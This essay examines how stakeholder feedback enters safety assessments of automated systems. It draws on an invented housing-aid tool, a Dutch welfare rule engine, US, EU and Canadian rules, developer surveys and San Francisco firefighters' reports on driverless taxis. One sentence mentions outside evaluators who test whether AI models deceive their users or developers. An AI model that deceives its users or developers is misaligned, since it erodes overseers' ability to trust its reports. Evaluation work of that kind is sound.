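# Stakeholder feedback in the safety assessment of automated systems, and its effect on trust and perceived transparency

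## Safety assessment, stakeholders and the kinds of trust

A safety assessment is a documented review of whether a system meets stated safety expectations. Reviewers answer set questions and record a verdict. Engineers have done this for decades in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry, and public bodies and companies now do it for automated systems. These are software systems that make or recommend decisions, or that act without a person directing each action. One common form of assessment is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry has formally used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from older safety-critical industries.

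An impact assessment is a review of how a system may affect people, and it can include safety. The international standard for these assessments, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers both benefits and harms, and has an annex on fitting the review to an organisation's other assessments.

Both kinds of review depend on knowing how a system affects people once it is running. Its builders see only some of these effects, and stakeholders may see the rest. A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, is subject to its decisions, works alongside it or bears its side effects.

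We use one invented example throughout. A city receives 40,000 applications for housing aid a year, 4,000 of them from people who need an interpreter. The city plans to screen applications with a tool that compares each one with the eligibility rules and recommends to a caseworker whether to take it forward or refuse it. Suppose the tool wrongly recommended refusal 400 times a year. That is 1% of all applications, a rate that a city council might well accept. But if all of those errors fell on people who need an interpreter, perhaps because the software misreads foreign payslips, the error rate for that group would be 10%, while the overall rate would still be 1%. Developers would find this in their test data only if they split the results by language, but an interpreter who sits with applicants every week may already know about it.

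Anyone who runs or evaluates such an assessment therefore has to consider how the city should gather stakeholder feedback, what that feedback adds to the safety judgement, and whether asking for it makes people trust the system more or see its governance as more open.

### The steps of an assessment

Feakins and colleagues describe the usual order of work in safety engineering: define the scope, identify hazards, assess and control the risks, set an acceptable level of risk, document the work and keep monitoring. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of a voluntary risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), groups much the same work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). NIST cautions that the actions under these headings are not a checklist and do not necessarily follow a sequence. It is now revising the framework.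 For the housing-aid tool, the work has six steps, and people outside the project team can contribute to each one.

| Step | What the assessors do | What outsiders can add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the system and its use | Describe the software, its intended uses, and the staff and procedures around it | Caseworkers and interpreters explain how applications really move through the office |
| Set expectations | Write down how much harm, and to whom, would be too much | Applicants explain what a wrongful refusal costs them and what risk they would tolerate |
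| Identify hazards | List the conditions that could lead to harm | Advice workers describe failures they have seen with earlier forms and tools |
| Gather evidence | Test the tool, run a pilot, collect records from similar systems | Applicants try the form, with and without an interpreter |
| Reach a verdict | Decide to launch, launch with conditions or stop, and record why | Stakeholders comment on a draft verdict or share in the decision |
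| Monitor | Track errors and complaints, and reopen the verdict if they warrant it | Applicants and caseworkers report problems, and applicants appeal |

Feakins and colleagues place the decision on acceptable risk after the hazard analysis. Setting the level beforehand prevents anyone from changing it to suit the results, though a newly found hazard will sometimes force a change. In the housing example, the city might set one limit on wrongful refusals overall and another for applicants who need an interpreter.

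Any ceiling on risk is likely to be above zero, so some risk remains after every reasonable precaution. Engineers call this residual risk. Feakins and colleagues write that the relevant and affected stakeholders, including regulators, users and developers, need to decide how much of it they will tolerate. A few pages later they give the decision to a "risk owner", the person or body with the legal or organisational duty. These two accounts are hard to reconcile. British practice lets the risk owner stop when the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. In the housing case, the risk owner is a city official and the city pays for further effort, but a family left without rent money bears the harm. Much of the case for including affected people in the assessment rests on this gap between who accepts the risk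 and who is harmed by it.

A hazard is a condition of the system or its use that can lead to harm, and risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Outside knowledge is most obviously useful for identifying hazards, and a real counterpart of the housing tool gives an idea of how it enters the assessment. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a rule engine that caseworkers in a Dutch city consult when they decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an industrial safety method that treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst first names the losses to prevent, such as the denial of benefits to someone entitled to them, and then maps who controls what and what information flows back to them. From this map, the analyst derives unsafe actions, such as a caseworker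 approving a mistaken recommendation, and then scenarios in which such an action leads to a loss.

Eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil-society organisations supplied material for the analysis, six of them by drawing on the map itself. An ombudsman's researcher suggested that a database check might fail because a citizen's records are out of date. A civil-society participant observed that the city's public register of algorithms stressed the caseworker's final say but could not convey the conditions under which caseworkers exercise it. de Troya and colleagues combined these points into a scenario in which the records are out of date, the caseworker lets the error through because they believe the tool simply applies the law, and an eligible person loses benefits. They conclude that the register alone would not have revealed such hazards. This compares the analysis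 only with the public register, not with what Avola's developers knew, since the researchers did not involve them. No benefit applicants took part either.

The assessment then needs evidence of how likely and how severe each harm is. NIST lists feedback from outside the development team as one basis for that estimate, alongside past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. It also calls for consulting affected communities during regular assessments, but "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation decides how much consultation it needs. A completed assessment can still rest on weak evidence. When de Troya and colleagues obtained the city's assessment of Avola's effect on fundamental rights, they found that the entry on error metrics described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them.

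Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a review that merely confirms what its sponsors had already decided. Good records help guard against this. A hazard log lists each hazard and what someone is doing about it. Similarly, a response log records each concern that a stakeholder raised, what the assessors decided about it, why, and who made the decision. Without a response log, an outsider cannot tell whether the assessors considered and rejected a concern or nobody read it.

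The verdict is also provisional. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a safety case that the people responsible for it continuously update from risk assessments, tests and operational monitoring. Feedback after launch has to reach someone with the power to act on it, and the State of Oregon's *User feedback mechanism* (2026) gives state agencies a simple check for this. Before continuing to use an AI system, its owner should be able to say that a human will see any output flagged as wrong and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system.

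### Who the stakeholders are

Users operate the system or act on its output. In the housing office, they are the caseworkers who read the tool's recommendations. The people subject to its decisions are the applicants, most of whom will never see the screen. Other workers do their jobs alongside the tool without operating it, such as an interpreter who helps an applicant with a form the city redesigned to suit the software. Bystanders include a landlord who goes unpaid for months while a tenant appeals against a mistaken refusal.

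The distinction between users and affected people matters because users are usually the easiest to ask, since they are employees with access to the system. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* separates end users from affected individuals and communities, who do not necessarily interact with the system, and ISO/IEC likewise lists directly affected parties separately from other interested parties. In what follows, "affected people" are those who bear a system's consequences, whether or not they use it. A caseworker can report that the tool is slow or that its explanations make no sense, but may never learn what happened to a family after the refusal letter went out.

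Some definitions of stakeholders are broader. The Alan Turing Institute's *Stakeholder Engagement Process*, a teaching guide from Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also includes people with the power to influence a project, which would bring in the mayor and possibly the software vendor. The narrower definition is more useful for a safety assessment because it keeps attention on the people a failure can affect. It is still worth adopting the guide's question of which characteristics put people in a position of advantage or vulnerability, since needing an interpreter is one of them.

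De Troya and colleagues deliberately chose ombudsman and civil-society staff to represent affected people, arguing that people can know a system has harmed them and still lack the legal or technical expertise to make their case. That is a good reason to invite representatives, but a weaker reason to invite only them. The ombudsman staff also had doubts about the exercise. One remarked that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the whole map.

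### Being informed, being consulted, sharing in the decision

The city can inform people of its plans, for example with a leaflet that explains the new tool in six languages. It can also consult them, as when the project team interviews fifty applicants before launch, but it remains free to go ahead whatever they say. If people share in the decision, the outcome depends partly on them, for example because the tool cannot launch until a panel that includes applicants has agreed. The Alan Turing Institute uses a four-part scale of inform, consult, partner and empower, and the last two involve some share in the decision.

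The same method can involve different levels of participation. In the institute's table of methods, a newsletter only informs, but a citizens' jury (12 to 24 people who deliberate for two to seven days) appears under all four headings because its level depends on what the organiser does with the jury's conclusion. A practical test is what happens if the participants say no. If the launch date doesn't change and no one has to answer them, the city has only informed them, whatever it called the event. The institute warns of "cosmetic" engagement that lends legitimacy to a project without substantial participation.

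NIST's framework mostly describes consultation. It calls for incorporating "adjudicated feedback", meaning feedback that someone has ruled on, and the organisation generally makes that ruling. This is not necessarily a defect. Applicants have a strong claim to a say in how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, but they have no special authority over whether a test measured the refusal rate correctly, and a panel's approval cannot make a faulty tool safe. Some systems also need less engagement than others. The Alan Turing Institute gives a spam filter as an example of a system that may need little.

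### Four outcomes, and when trust is warranted

Organisations often hope that participation will "build trust", and under that phrase they run together at least four different things.

Perceived transparency is how open people believe a decision process to be. It can be greater or less than the organisation's actual disclosure. One aim of the national scheme behind the Dutch register is to increase trust in government, but the register's entry for Avola recorded only that the city had carried out its data-protection and fundamental-rights assessments, not who took part or what the results were. One ombudsman's researcher said that the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and de Troya and colleagues warn that merely declaring an assessment may give the public a false sense of security. Conversely, a city could publish 300 pages and still seem secretive to its residents because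 they cannot find the page that concerns them.

Procedure acceptance is how fair and acceptable people find the way a decision was made, and decision acceptance is how fair and acceptable they find the decision itself. An applicant may think that the city consulted properly before it adopted the screening tool but that it was wrong to adopt it. Another may regard the consultation as a sham but be glad of the tool because she waited five months for aid last year. If a survey asks only whether people are "satisfied with how the city introduced the tool", researchers cannot separate the two kinds of acceptance in the answers.

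Trust concerns what people expect of the system and what they are prepared to risk on it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines it in relation to a "contract", a particular thing the system is supposed to do. A person trusts the system when they believe it can keep to the contract and accept being vulnerable if it does not. A question about trust should therefore specify the contract, since an applicant may trust the tool to keep her data private without trusting it to read her payslip. The definition also requires something to be at stake, which differs from person to person. In the paper's example, a loan officer who relies on a credit score risks a default, while the applicant risks being refused a loan she deserves. Jacovi and colleagues add that the applicant's side of the example applies only if she has a choice about the system.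 Most people who need housing aid have no such choice, so we can infer very little about how many trust the tool from how many submit to it.

Trustworthiness, by contrast, is the system's actual ability to keep to the contract. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) stresses that trust does not automatically match trustworthiness, because trust is an attitude that users grant for their own reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when trustworthiness causes it, and they test for this by asking whether the trust would change if someone altered the system's real performance. In their example, trust produced by a polished interface is unwarranted even when the model is sound, because it would survive a collapse in the model's accuracy. Such trust may often turn out fine, since well-funded projects tend to have both good interfaces and good models.

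A public meeting, like the polished interface, can raise applicants' trust in the tool without making it more accurate. The added trust is warranted if the meeting leads the city to repair the fault with foreign payslips and applicants trust the tool more because wrongful refusals have fallen. But if the fault is still there and they trust the tool more because the officials were courteous, the meeting has done harm, since some of them will take a mistaken refusal for a correct one and not appeal. Too little trust also does harm, because people who wrongly expect the tool to reject them may never apply. Applicants who learn from a consultation that the tool fails one in ten of them ought to trust it less, and the city would be wrong to count this as a failure of engagement.

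The useful measure for an assessment is therefore whether people trust safer systems more. Suppose the city described the same consultation to two groups of applicants and gave each group an accurate error record, one for a tool that wrongly refuses 400 people a year and the other for a tool that wrongly refuses 40. If the consultation raised trust by the same amount in both groups, nobody could use the increase to judge which tool was safer.

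## What assessment rules require and what organisations do

Most official rules for assessing automated systems mention feedback from people outside the project team, but they differ on whether an organisation must seek it, whom it must ask, and whether the public learns the result.

US federal agencies must follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises how agencies spend and operate. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system may affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended that article in July. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal systems that make administrative decisions about citizens. An opinion essay on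 Schneier on Security, *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026), presents the directive as a more participatory model than the American one. NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC standard are voluntary.

| Instrument | Is feedback mandatory? | From whom? | At what stage? | Must the organisation publish the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | Yes, for high-impact uses, "where appropriate" | End users and the public | Design, development and use | Agencies list the steps they took, but need not publish what people told them |
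| EU AI Act, Article 27 | No. The assessment is mandatory from December 2027, but consultation is optional | The preamble suggests representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society | Before first use | Organisations send the results to a regulator, and public authorities enter a summary in an EU database |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes | Certain stakeholders | From the conception of the project | Yes, the results of the impact assessment |
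| NIST framework, Measure 3.3 | No | End users and affected communities | Mainly once the system is running | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | No | Directly affected people and other interested parties | Whenever the organisation makes or revises an assessment | No |

### How firm the duties are

OMB's requirement applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things such as housing and credit. Agencies must give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, and must use that feedback to inform their decisions. The words "where appropriate" leave them some discretion. OMB's suggested methods include usability tests, open requests for comment, customer surveys and public hearings. An agency can therefore report that it sought feedback after running a usability test with its own caseworkers, even if it never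 heard from applicants.

Article 27 of the AI Act covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. In a European city, the housing-aid tool would probably fall under it, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging who is eligible for public benefits. The city would have to identify the groups its tool is likely to affect, set out the harms they might suffer, and describe how they could complain, but it would not have to consult any of them. The Act mentions consultation only in recital 96 of its preamble, which states that organisations "could involve" representatives of affected groups. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own.

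European data-protection law is slightly firmer. Under Article 35(9) of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that assesses a risky use of personal data must seek the views of the people concerned, or of their representatives, again "where appropriate". The 2026 amendments allow an organisation to refer to its data-protection assessment in its assessment of fundamental rights, or to copy parts of it across, and require the EU's AI Office to draw up a questionnaire to simplify the work. A city could therefore reuse either a consultation it has already held or its explanation of why it thought a consultation inappropriate.

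No organisation has yet had to comply with Article 27. The amendments postponed the compliance date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's list, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. According to the preamble of the amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected.

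Canada comes closest to requiring consultation from the start, but Schneier on Security recommends adding a public comment period and an obligation to respond to comments in substance before departments put AI to sensitive uses. The obligation to respond would amount to requiring a response log, which none of the five instruments does.

NIST's Measure 3.3 is mostly about what happens after launch. NIST calls for processes that let end users and affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes, and for organisations to build these processes into the metrics they use to evaluate the system. A housing office that followed the measure would treat successful appeals as evidence about the tool's error rate, whereas many offices would leave them with the complaints desk. But an organisation can adopt NIST's framework and skip this measure without penalty.

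### What US agencies report about themselves

The American duty to consult is the easiest to check because US agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI systems. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes a question about the steps an agency has taken to consult end users and the public and incorporate their feedback. Agencies choose answers from a list, and they have to answer only for high-impact systems that are fully deployed.

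AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which an outside group built from OMB's data, lists 3,611 systems, of which agencies designated 445 as high-impact. Agencies answered the questions on feedback for those 445 as follows.

| Agencies' answer on feedback | High-impact systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 47 | 11% |
| In progress | 81 | 18% |
| Blank | 317 | 71% |

Agencies need not answer for systems still in development or on trial, so the 317 blanks cannot all be counted as breaches of the rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs alone accounts for 215 of the 445, but it had only 90 high-impact systems in full use in April 2026. AI Analytics labels the column "public consultation", but OMB's question also covers end users, so some of the 47 "established" entries may reflect consultation with staff only.

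*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a report from the think tank Brookings, looked only at deployed systems and found that more than 85% of the high-impact ones lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages risk. This is stronger evidence of poor compliance, but it covers every required field, so a system with a blank entry on appeals would count among the 85% even if its feedback process were excellent. Neither figure gives the share of deployed high-impact systems whose agencies listen to the people affected.

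Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the required practices in place or stop using the systems, and the deadline had some effect. The trade publication FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine risk-management fields for its 90 deployed systems and had retired four others or moved them back to development. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any system that did not meet the requirements. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, among others, had posted no update.

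Agencies also decide which systems the duty covers. OMB presumes that certain uses, such as deciding who can get public housing, are high-impact, but an agency can rebut this by finding that the AI's output is not a "principal basis" for the decision. Agencies ruled out 110 systems in the presumed categories, FedScoop reported in *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings report, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's version of the policy, thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI plays any part in the decision.

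Two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security applied the test differently. Brookings found that Immigration and Customs Enforcement excluded systems whose output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection kept the high-impact label on systems while noting that their output was not the sole basis for action. Some exclusions look reasonable, such as the Department of Energy's removal of the label from two general-purpose Microsoft office assistants. The housing-aid tool is a harder case. If a federal agency ran it, officials could argue that no duty to seek feedback applies because a caseworker makes every decision. But in the Dutch scenario that de Troya and colleagues built, a caseworker approves a mistaken recommendation because the software supposedly just applies the law, so in practice the tool's output determines the decision.

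### What companies do without a duty

Private developers mostly face advice rather than rules. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, examined 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, none of them private companies, to find out why they recommend involving stakeholders. Twenty-six organisations wanted to shift some decision-making power towards affected people, and the same number wanted developers to understand the setting in which a system would operate. Twenty-two hoped to anticipate risks better. Fewer mentioned public understanding and trust (16) or wanted to make public scrutiny possible (15).

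The researchers then surveyed 130 people who work on AI systems and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one specific system the respondent had worked on, which made it harder to answer with good intentions instead of actual practice. Respondents had involved outsiders mainly to learn what users and customers needed (58%) or to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 14% did so to increase public trust, and 11% to give the people affected some agency.

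The choice of participants followed from these motives. End users took part in 58% of the projects and outside subject experts in 23%. The survey allows a comparison between the non-users a project affected and those it involved.

| Group | Respondents who said their system affected it | Respondents who said they involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who are not users | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

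At least about two-thirds of the projects affecting non-users left them out, and at least about six-sevenths of those affecting the general public left the public out. These are minimums because they assume that every project that involved a group also affected it. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group when they expected their system to affect it, and found no significant difference. But only about five respondents had involved the public, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

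Most of the involvement also came late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), by which time a company has usually decided what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees described working out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. Three had used outside views to check whether a purpose management had chosen was worth pursuing.

The interviewees gave several reasons. Eight of the ten saw a potential conflict between their company's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell it, and seven described conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One interviewee, who was under pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared about the risks only as a source of bad press. Kallina and colleagues also cite earlier interviews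 by Groves and colleagues, in which practitioners knew the best practices for public participation but rarely saw them used, and often blamed a lack of time and money.

These respondents were not a random sample of the industry. Most came from a paid research panel, and they were mostly male and based in Britain. The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already favoured it, so practice elsewhere may be worse. The survey measured whom developers involved but not what happened to the systems afterwards, so it does not show whether projects that consulted more widely turned out safer.

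*To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes a review of 80 initiatives that set out to be participatory. The "vast majority", which the article does not quantify, consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real decision-making power. Kallina and colleagues describe what is probably the same review, a study of 80 research articles, and also report that most projects involved stakeholders without letting them influence the core objectives. If the two are the same, the finding concerns academic projects, whose researchers face less commercial pressure than companies do and have more reason to care about participation for its own sake.

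Not all of these projects are failures. A community that advises on the wording of a form can prevent real harm, and some projects have no larger decision left to share. The OECD article, whose author does fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, reports a more worrying problem. Even highly participatory arrangements often dissolve at launch, and control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. Its owners then continue to retrain it, update it and extend it to new places, so a panel of applicants that approved the housing-aid tool in March would have no say over the version running in November.

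### Outside experts are a different kind of outsider

The companies that build the most capable AI models also let some outsiders evaluate their models, though not the people those models affect. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has evaluated models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. So has Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model deceives its users or developers. Unlike bank examiners, these evaluators generally depend on the company to grant them access.

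Arrangements like these address a serious weakness of safety assessment, which is that the developer otherwise assesses its own work. An assessor with inside access can examine a model before release and look at evidence that the public could not obtain or interpret. But independence from the company does not give an assessor experience of the consequences. A METR researcher may establish that a model follows instructions reliably without knowing that the city's applicants photograph their payslips on old phones, or that they are afraid to appeal. Testing the model more thoroughly would not reveal this, because these are facts about the housing office.

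The developer of a general-purpose model will also struggle to find affected people, since it cannot know every way customers will use its product. The city can find them because it knows who applies for housing aid. OMB's rules require an independent review by someone within the agency who did not work on the system, and list feedback from end users and the public as a separate item. Kallina and colleagues would also use different terms for the two, with "expert involvement" for specialists and "participatory development" only for projects that include affected non-users and communities at particular risk.

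### Whether to make consultation compulsory

The best argument for a legal duty to consult stakeholders is that voluntary consultation reaches the people a company already has reason to please. A firm that ignores its customers loses sales, but applicants for housing aid cannot simply apply to another city, and the law can supply the missing incentive. In Kallina and colleagues' survey, only 28% of respondents had involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements, but those who had ranked this as their second most important reason. The researchers propose a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, in which developers would have to report how they agreed the system's purpose with affected communities. Legislators would not have to invent a method for this, because practical ones already exist, including a toolkit from the research institute Data & Society.

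Cost is an obvious objection. The OECD article's author is helping to build a voice-based system for reporting crises in Malawi, where travel, translation and payments to participants come to more than a typical AI development budget. The author regards this spending as an investment that reduces the risk of people rejecting the system. That may be right for a crisis-reporting service that is useless unless villagers trust it, but the argument is less persuasive for a small agency that wants software to sort its incoming post.

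Consultation also takes time, and in the United States the Paperwork Reduction Act can make it slower. OMB, which requires agencies to seek feedback, must also approve some of their surveys and forms in advance. Brookings reports that this approval can take six to nine months, so it may delay the questionnaires agencies would use to get that feedback.

Delaying a launch for consultation can harm the people the consultation should protect. Suppose caseworkers without the tool wrongly refuse 600 applicants a year, and the tool would reduce this to 400. Postponing the launch by six months would then cause 100 additional wrongful refusals. If the consultation reveals the fault with foreign payslips, and repairing it cuts the tool's errors to 40 a year, the refusals prevented by the repair would make up for the delay in less than four months. If the consultation reveals nothing, the additional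 refusals would bring no benefit. A sensible duty to consult would therefore allow a limited pilot while consultation continues. OMB exempts pilots from its minimum practices if they are small and short, the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and, where possible, people can opt out.

The evidence best supports the objection that a duty to consult could become box-ticking. The companies in Kallina and colleagues' survey that worried about compliance tended to consult lawyers and subject experts, and a new duty might simply give those experts another form to approve. Some US agencies met their deadline partly by changing a system's label. A hollow consultation can be worse than none because, according to the OECD article, "we consulted the community" becomes a justification for deployment. Consultation that changes nothing may also discourage people from taking part again.

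These concerns justify drafting the duty carefully, but they don't justify having no duty, because organisations already do a great deal of voluntary consultation with the wrong people. A useful rule would require organisations to consult affected people as well as users, and would apply whenever a system contributes to a serious decision, even if a human signs off on it. It could let organisations choose their method, provided they publish their answer to each concern. Publishing answers takes much less work than gathering views, and it gives outsiders something to check. It is still uncertain whether such a rule would make systems safer. Neither the US inventories nor the company survey measures harm, so the case for compulsory consultation depends heavily on how much affected people know that developers do not.

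## What affected people report that developers miss

A developer's tests cover only the situations someone on the team thought of. If the makers of the housing-aid tool expect scanned payslips, they may never test it on applicants' phone photographs. The figures a team tracks likewise cover only the harms someone chose in advance to count. An office that counts wrongful refusals will not notice applicants who give up halfway through the new form, because nobody refused them. Other harms fall on people who never use the system. An unpaid landlord will complain to the tenant, and the software team will never hear about it.

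All of these gaps appeared when driverless taxis came to San Francisco, and officials there documented them unusually well.

### What the firefighters recorded

General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo began running driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022. The California Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether an autonomous vehicle may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission licenses services that carry passengers. The city could object to a permit but not refuse one.

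At about four in the morning on 5 April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a burning building came up behind a rubbish truck that had stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have gone around it, but an empty self-driving Cruise car coming the other way stopped beside the truck, and the engine could not move until the rubbish collector ran back and drove off. This is the first account in a file of incident reports from the San Francisco Fire Department (2023). The car had hit nothing, so a test of its driving might well have counted the stop as a success.

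Other reports describe plainer failures. In June 2022, a driverless car stopped at water-filled hoses across a street during a fire, then drove over them at 10 to 15 miles an hour. In March 2023, after a storm brought down overhead trolley wires, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape, caught a wire on their roofs and dragged it for half a block. The transit agency had already cut the power. A month later, a Waymo car stopped in front of a fire truck on a single-lane street. An officer asked the remote operator to move it into a driveway. The operator said they understood, but the car stayed where it was.

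Senior officers mostly marked these early reports "contents noted" and passed them on. The city cited 18 of them when it wrote to the CPUC in the spring of 2023. By 8 August there were 55, according to Mission Local (2023). Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, the city's presentation to the CPUC that month, sorted the incidents into five types:

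- cars blocking the way to an emergency
- cars blocking a fire station
- cars touching or nearly touching crew or equipment
- cars entering an emergency scene
- cars driving unpredictably close to one

Residents and city workers had separately reported almost 600 cases of street interference of all kinds, which the city thought was a fraction of the true number.

The firefighters also explained why the companies' remedy did not work. Anyone who found a car in the way was supposed to phone the company or talk to a remote adviser through the car's window. *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19144* (City and County of San Francisco, 2023) cites Deputy Chief Darius Luttropp's testimony that firefighters generally do not carry phones on emergency calls. Waymo said it had trained more than 900 of the city's police officers and firefighters, and that feedback from emergency workers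 had led to features such as a QR code for contacting the company quickly, though this is little help to a firefighter without a phone. The city said the training did not address current problems, and asked the companies to develop improvements in workshops with emergency crews.

### Why the crash figures looked clean

The companies had to report collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, but this requirement did not cover a car that blocked a fire engine without hitting anything. If the delay lets a fire spread, the loss appears in the fire department's statistics with no link to the car.

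CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's service, relied on those collision reports. They showed that no driverless Waymo vehicle in California had been in a collision that injured anyone. This was encouraging evidence about crashes, but not about whether the vehicles blocked fire engines, and the state had no better figures. Companies did not have to count incidents other than collisions, such as cars stopping when they should be moving, and the CPUC acknowledged in a later decision that its programmes had not required detailed information about them.

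The robotaxi companies first gave San Francisco some numbers at a public meeting on 7 August 2023, three days before the CPUC voted. Waymo reported that it had needed to retrieve a car 58 times, with an average response time of 10 minutes. Waymo had itself defined what counted as a retrieval, and it did not explain when it started measuring the response time. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the same meeting that a fire can double in size in one minute.

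| Record | What it counted | Figure before the vote | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire department reports | Interference that a member of staff wrote up | 55 | Incidents nobody wrote up |
| City's log of street incidents | Interference that residents and city workers reported | Almost 600 | Stops that nobody saw or reported |
| Federal crash reports | Collisions | No injury collisions for driverless Waymo cars in California | Blocked roads and near misses |
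| Waymo's retrievals | Stops after which Waymo sent people to the car | 58 | Cars that Waymo got moving remotely |

None of these records could show how often a car blocked an emergency vehicle per mile driven. The companies were best placed to calculate that rate, since they had the mileage and the vehicles' logs.

### How the regulator weighed the reports

Fortune (2023) reported that the CPUC voted three to one to approve unlimited, round-the-clock service for both companies. In its resolution on Waymo, the CPUC called unplanned stops and poor interactions with emergency crews hazards to public safety, and accepted that near misses "may be important leading indicators" of serious incidents. But it described the city's examples as "anecdotes" that were not robust enough to change its findings.

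The outcome depended heavily on the assessment's criteria. Under rules the CPUC had adopted in 2020, a company needed a DMV permit, a complete application and a reasonable plan for protecting passengers. The rules set no minimum standard for performance on the street, and the CPUC left the vehicles' technical safety to the DMV. Without a written limit on interference, fire reports probably could not have led to a refusal, however many there were. The city's transport agency, SFMTA, had argued that neither regulator, when writing its rules, anticipated the hazards that appeared once driverless service began.

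The commissioners disagreed about how to proceed with limited evidence. Genevieve Shiroma, who cast the only opposing vote, said the commission lacked the information to evaluate safety and that approval was premature, according to Firehouse's *Despite Public Safety Concerns, CA Driverless Taxis Get Green Light*. John Reynolds, previously Cruise's top lawyer, dismissed the fire department's incident reports as anecdotal and lacking rigour.

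Reynolds had a point about rates, since fifty-five reports cannot show whether interference happens once in ten thousand miles or once in a million. But one credible account of a car driving over a fire hose in use is enough for an assessor to list the hazard. The rate matters later, when deciding how much risk to accept. The commission also held the city to a standard that only the companies could meet, without having required them to collect the data, though it had begun work on new reporting rules in May 2023. The city had suggested limiting the fleet's size and keeping it out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours until the data came in.

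Not all stakeholders agreed with the fire department. Waymo's application attracted 38 letters of support and three that objected or raised concerns. Supporters included the American Council of the Blind, centres for older people and a toy charity linked to the firefighters' union. Blind people who can summon a car without depending on a driver count as affected people, as do people waiting for an ambulance. But the number of letters on each side doesn't show whether a car will stop on a fire hose.

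About a week after the vote, a fire truck hit a Cruise taxi at a junction, and the taxi's passenger needed treatment. The DMV then persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown officials an incomplete video, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dragging a pedestrian was a different failure from the ones the firefighters had reported, so this crash does not prove that they were right.

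### What the rules ask for now

In November 2024, the CPUC (2024) began requiring companies to report stoppages. California also passed a law that year in response to concerns from San Francisco's public safety officials, and the DMV wrote it into new regulations in April 2026. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out the main changes. Companies must prepare a safety case, answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds, and direct their cars to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's order. In 2023, the DMV's only formal sanctions were to suspend or revoke a permit, but it can now restrict a fleet's size, location or speed.

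Companies must also report whether a stranded car blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene. The DMV had previously learned of such stoppages only from social media and the news. It added the question to its form four years after the first report in the fire department's file.

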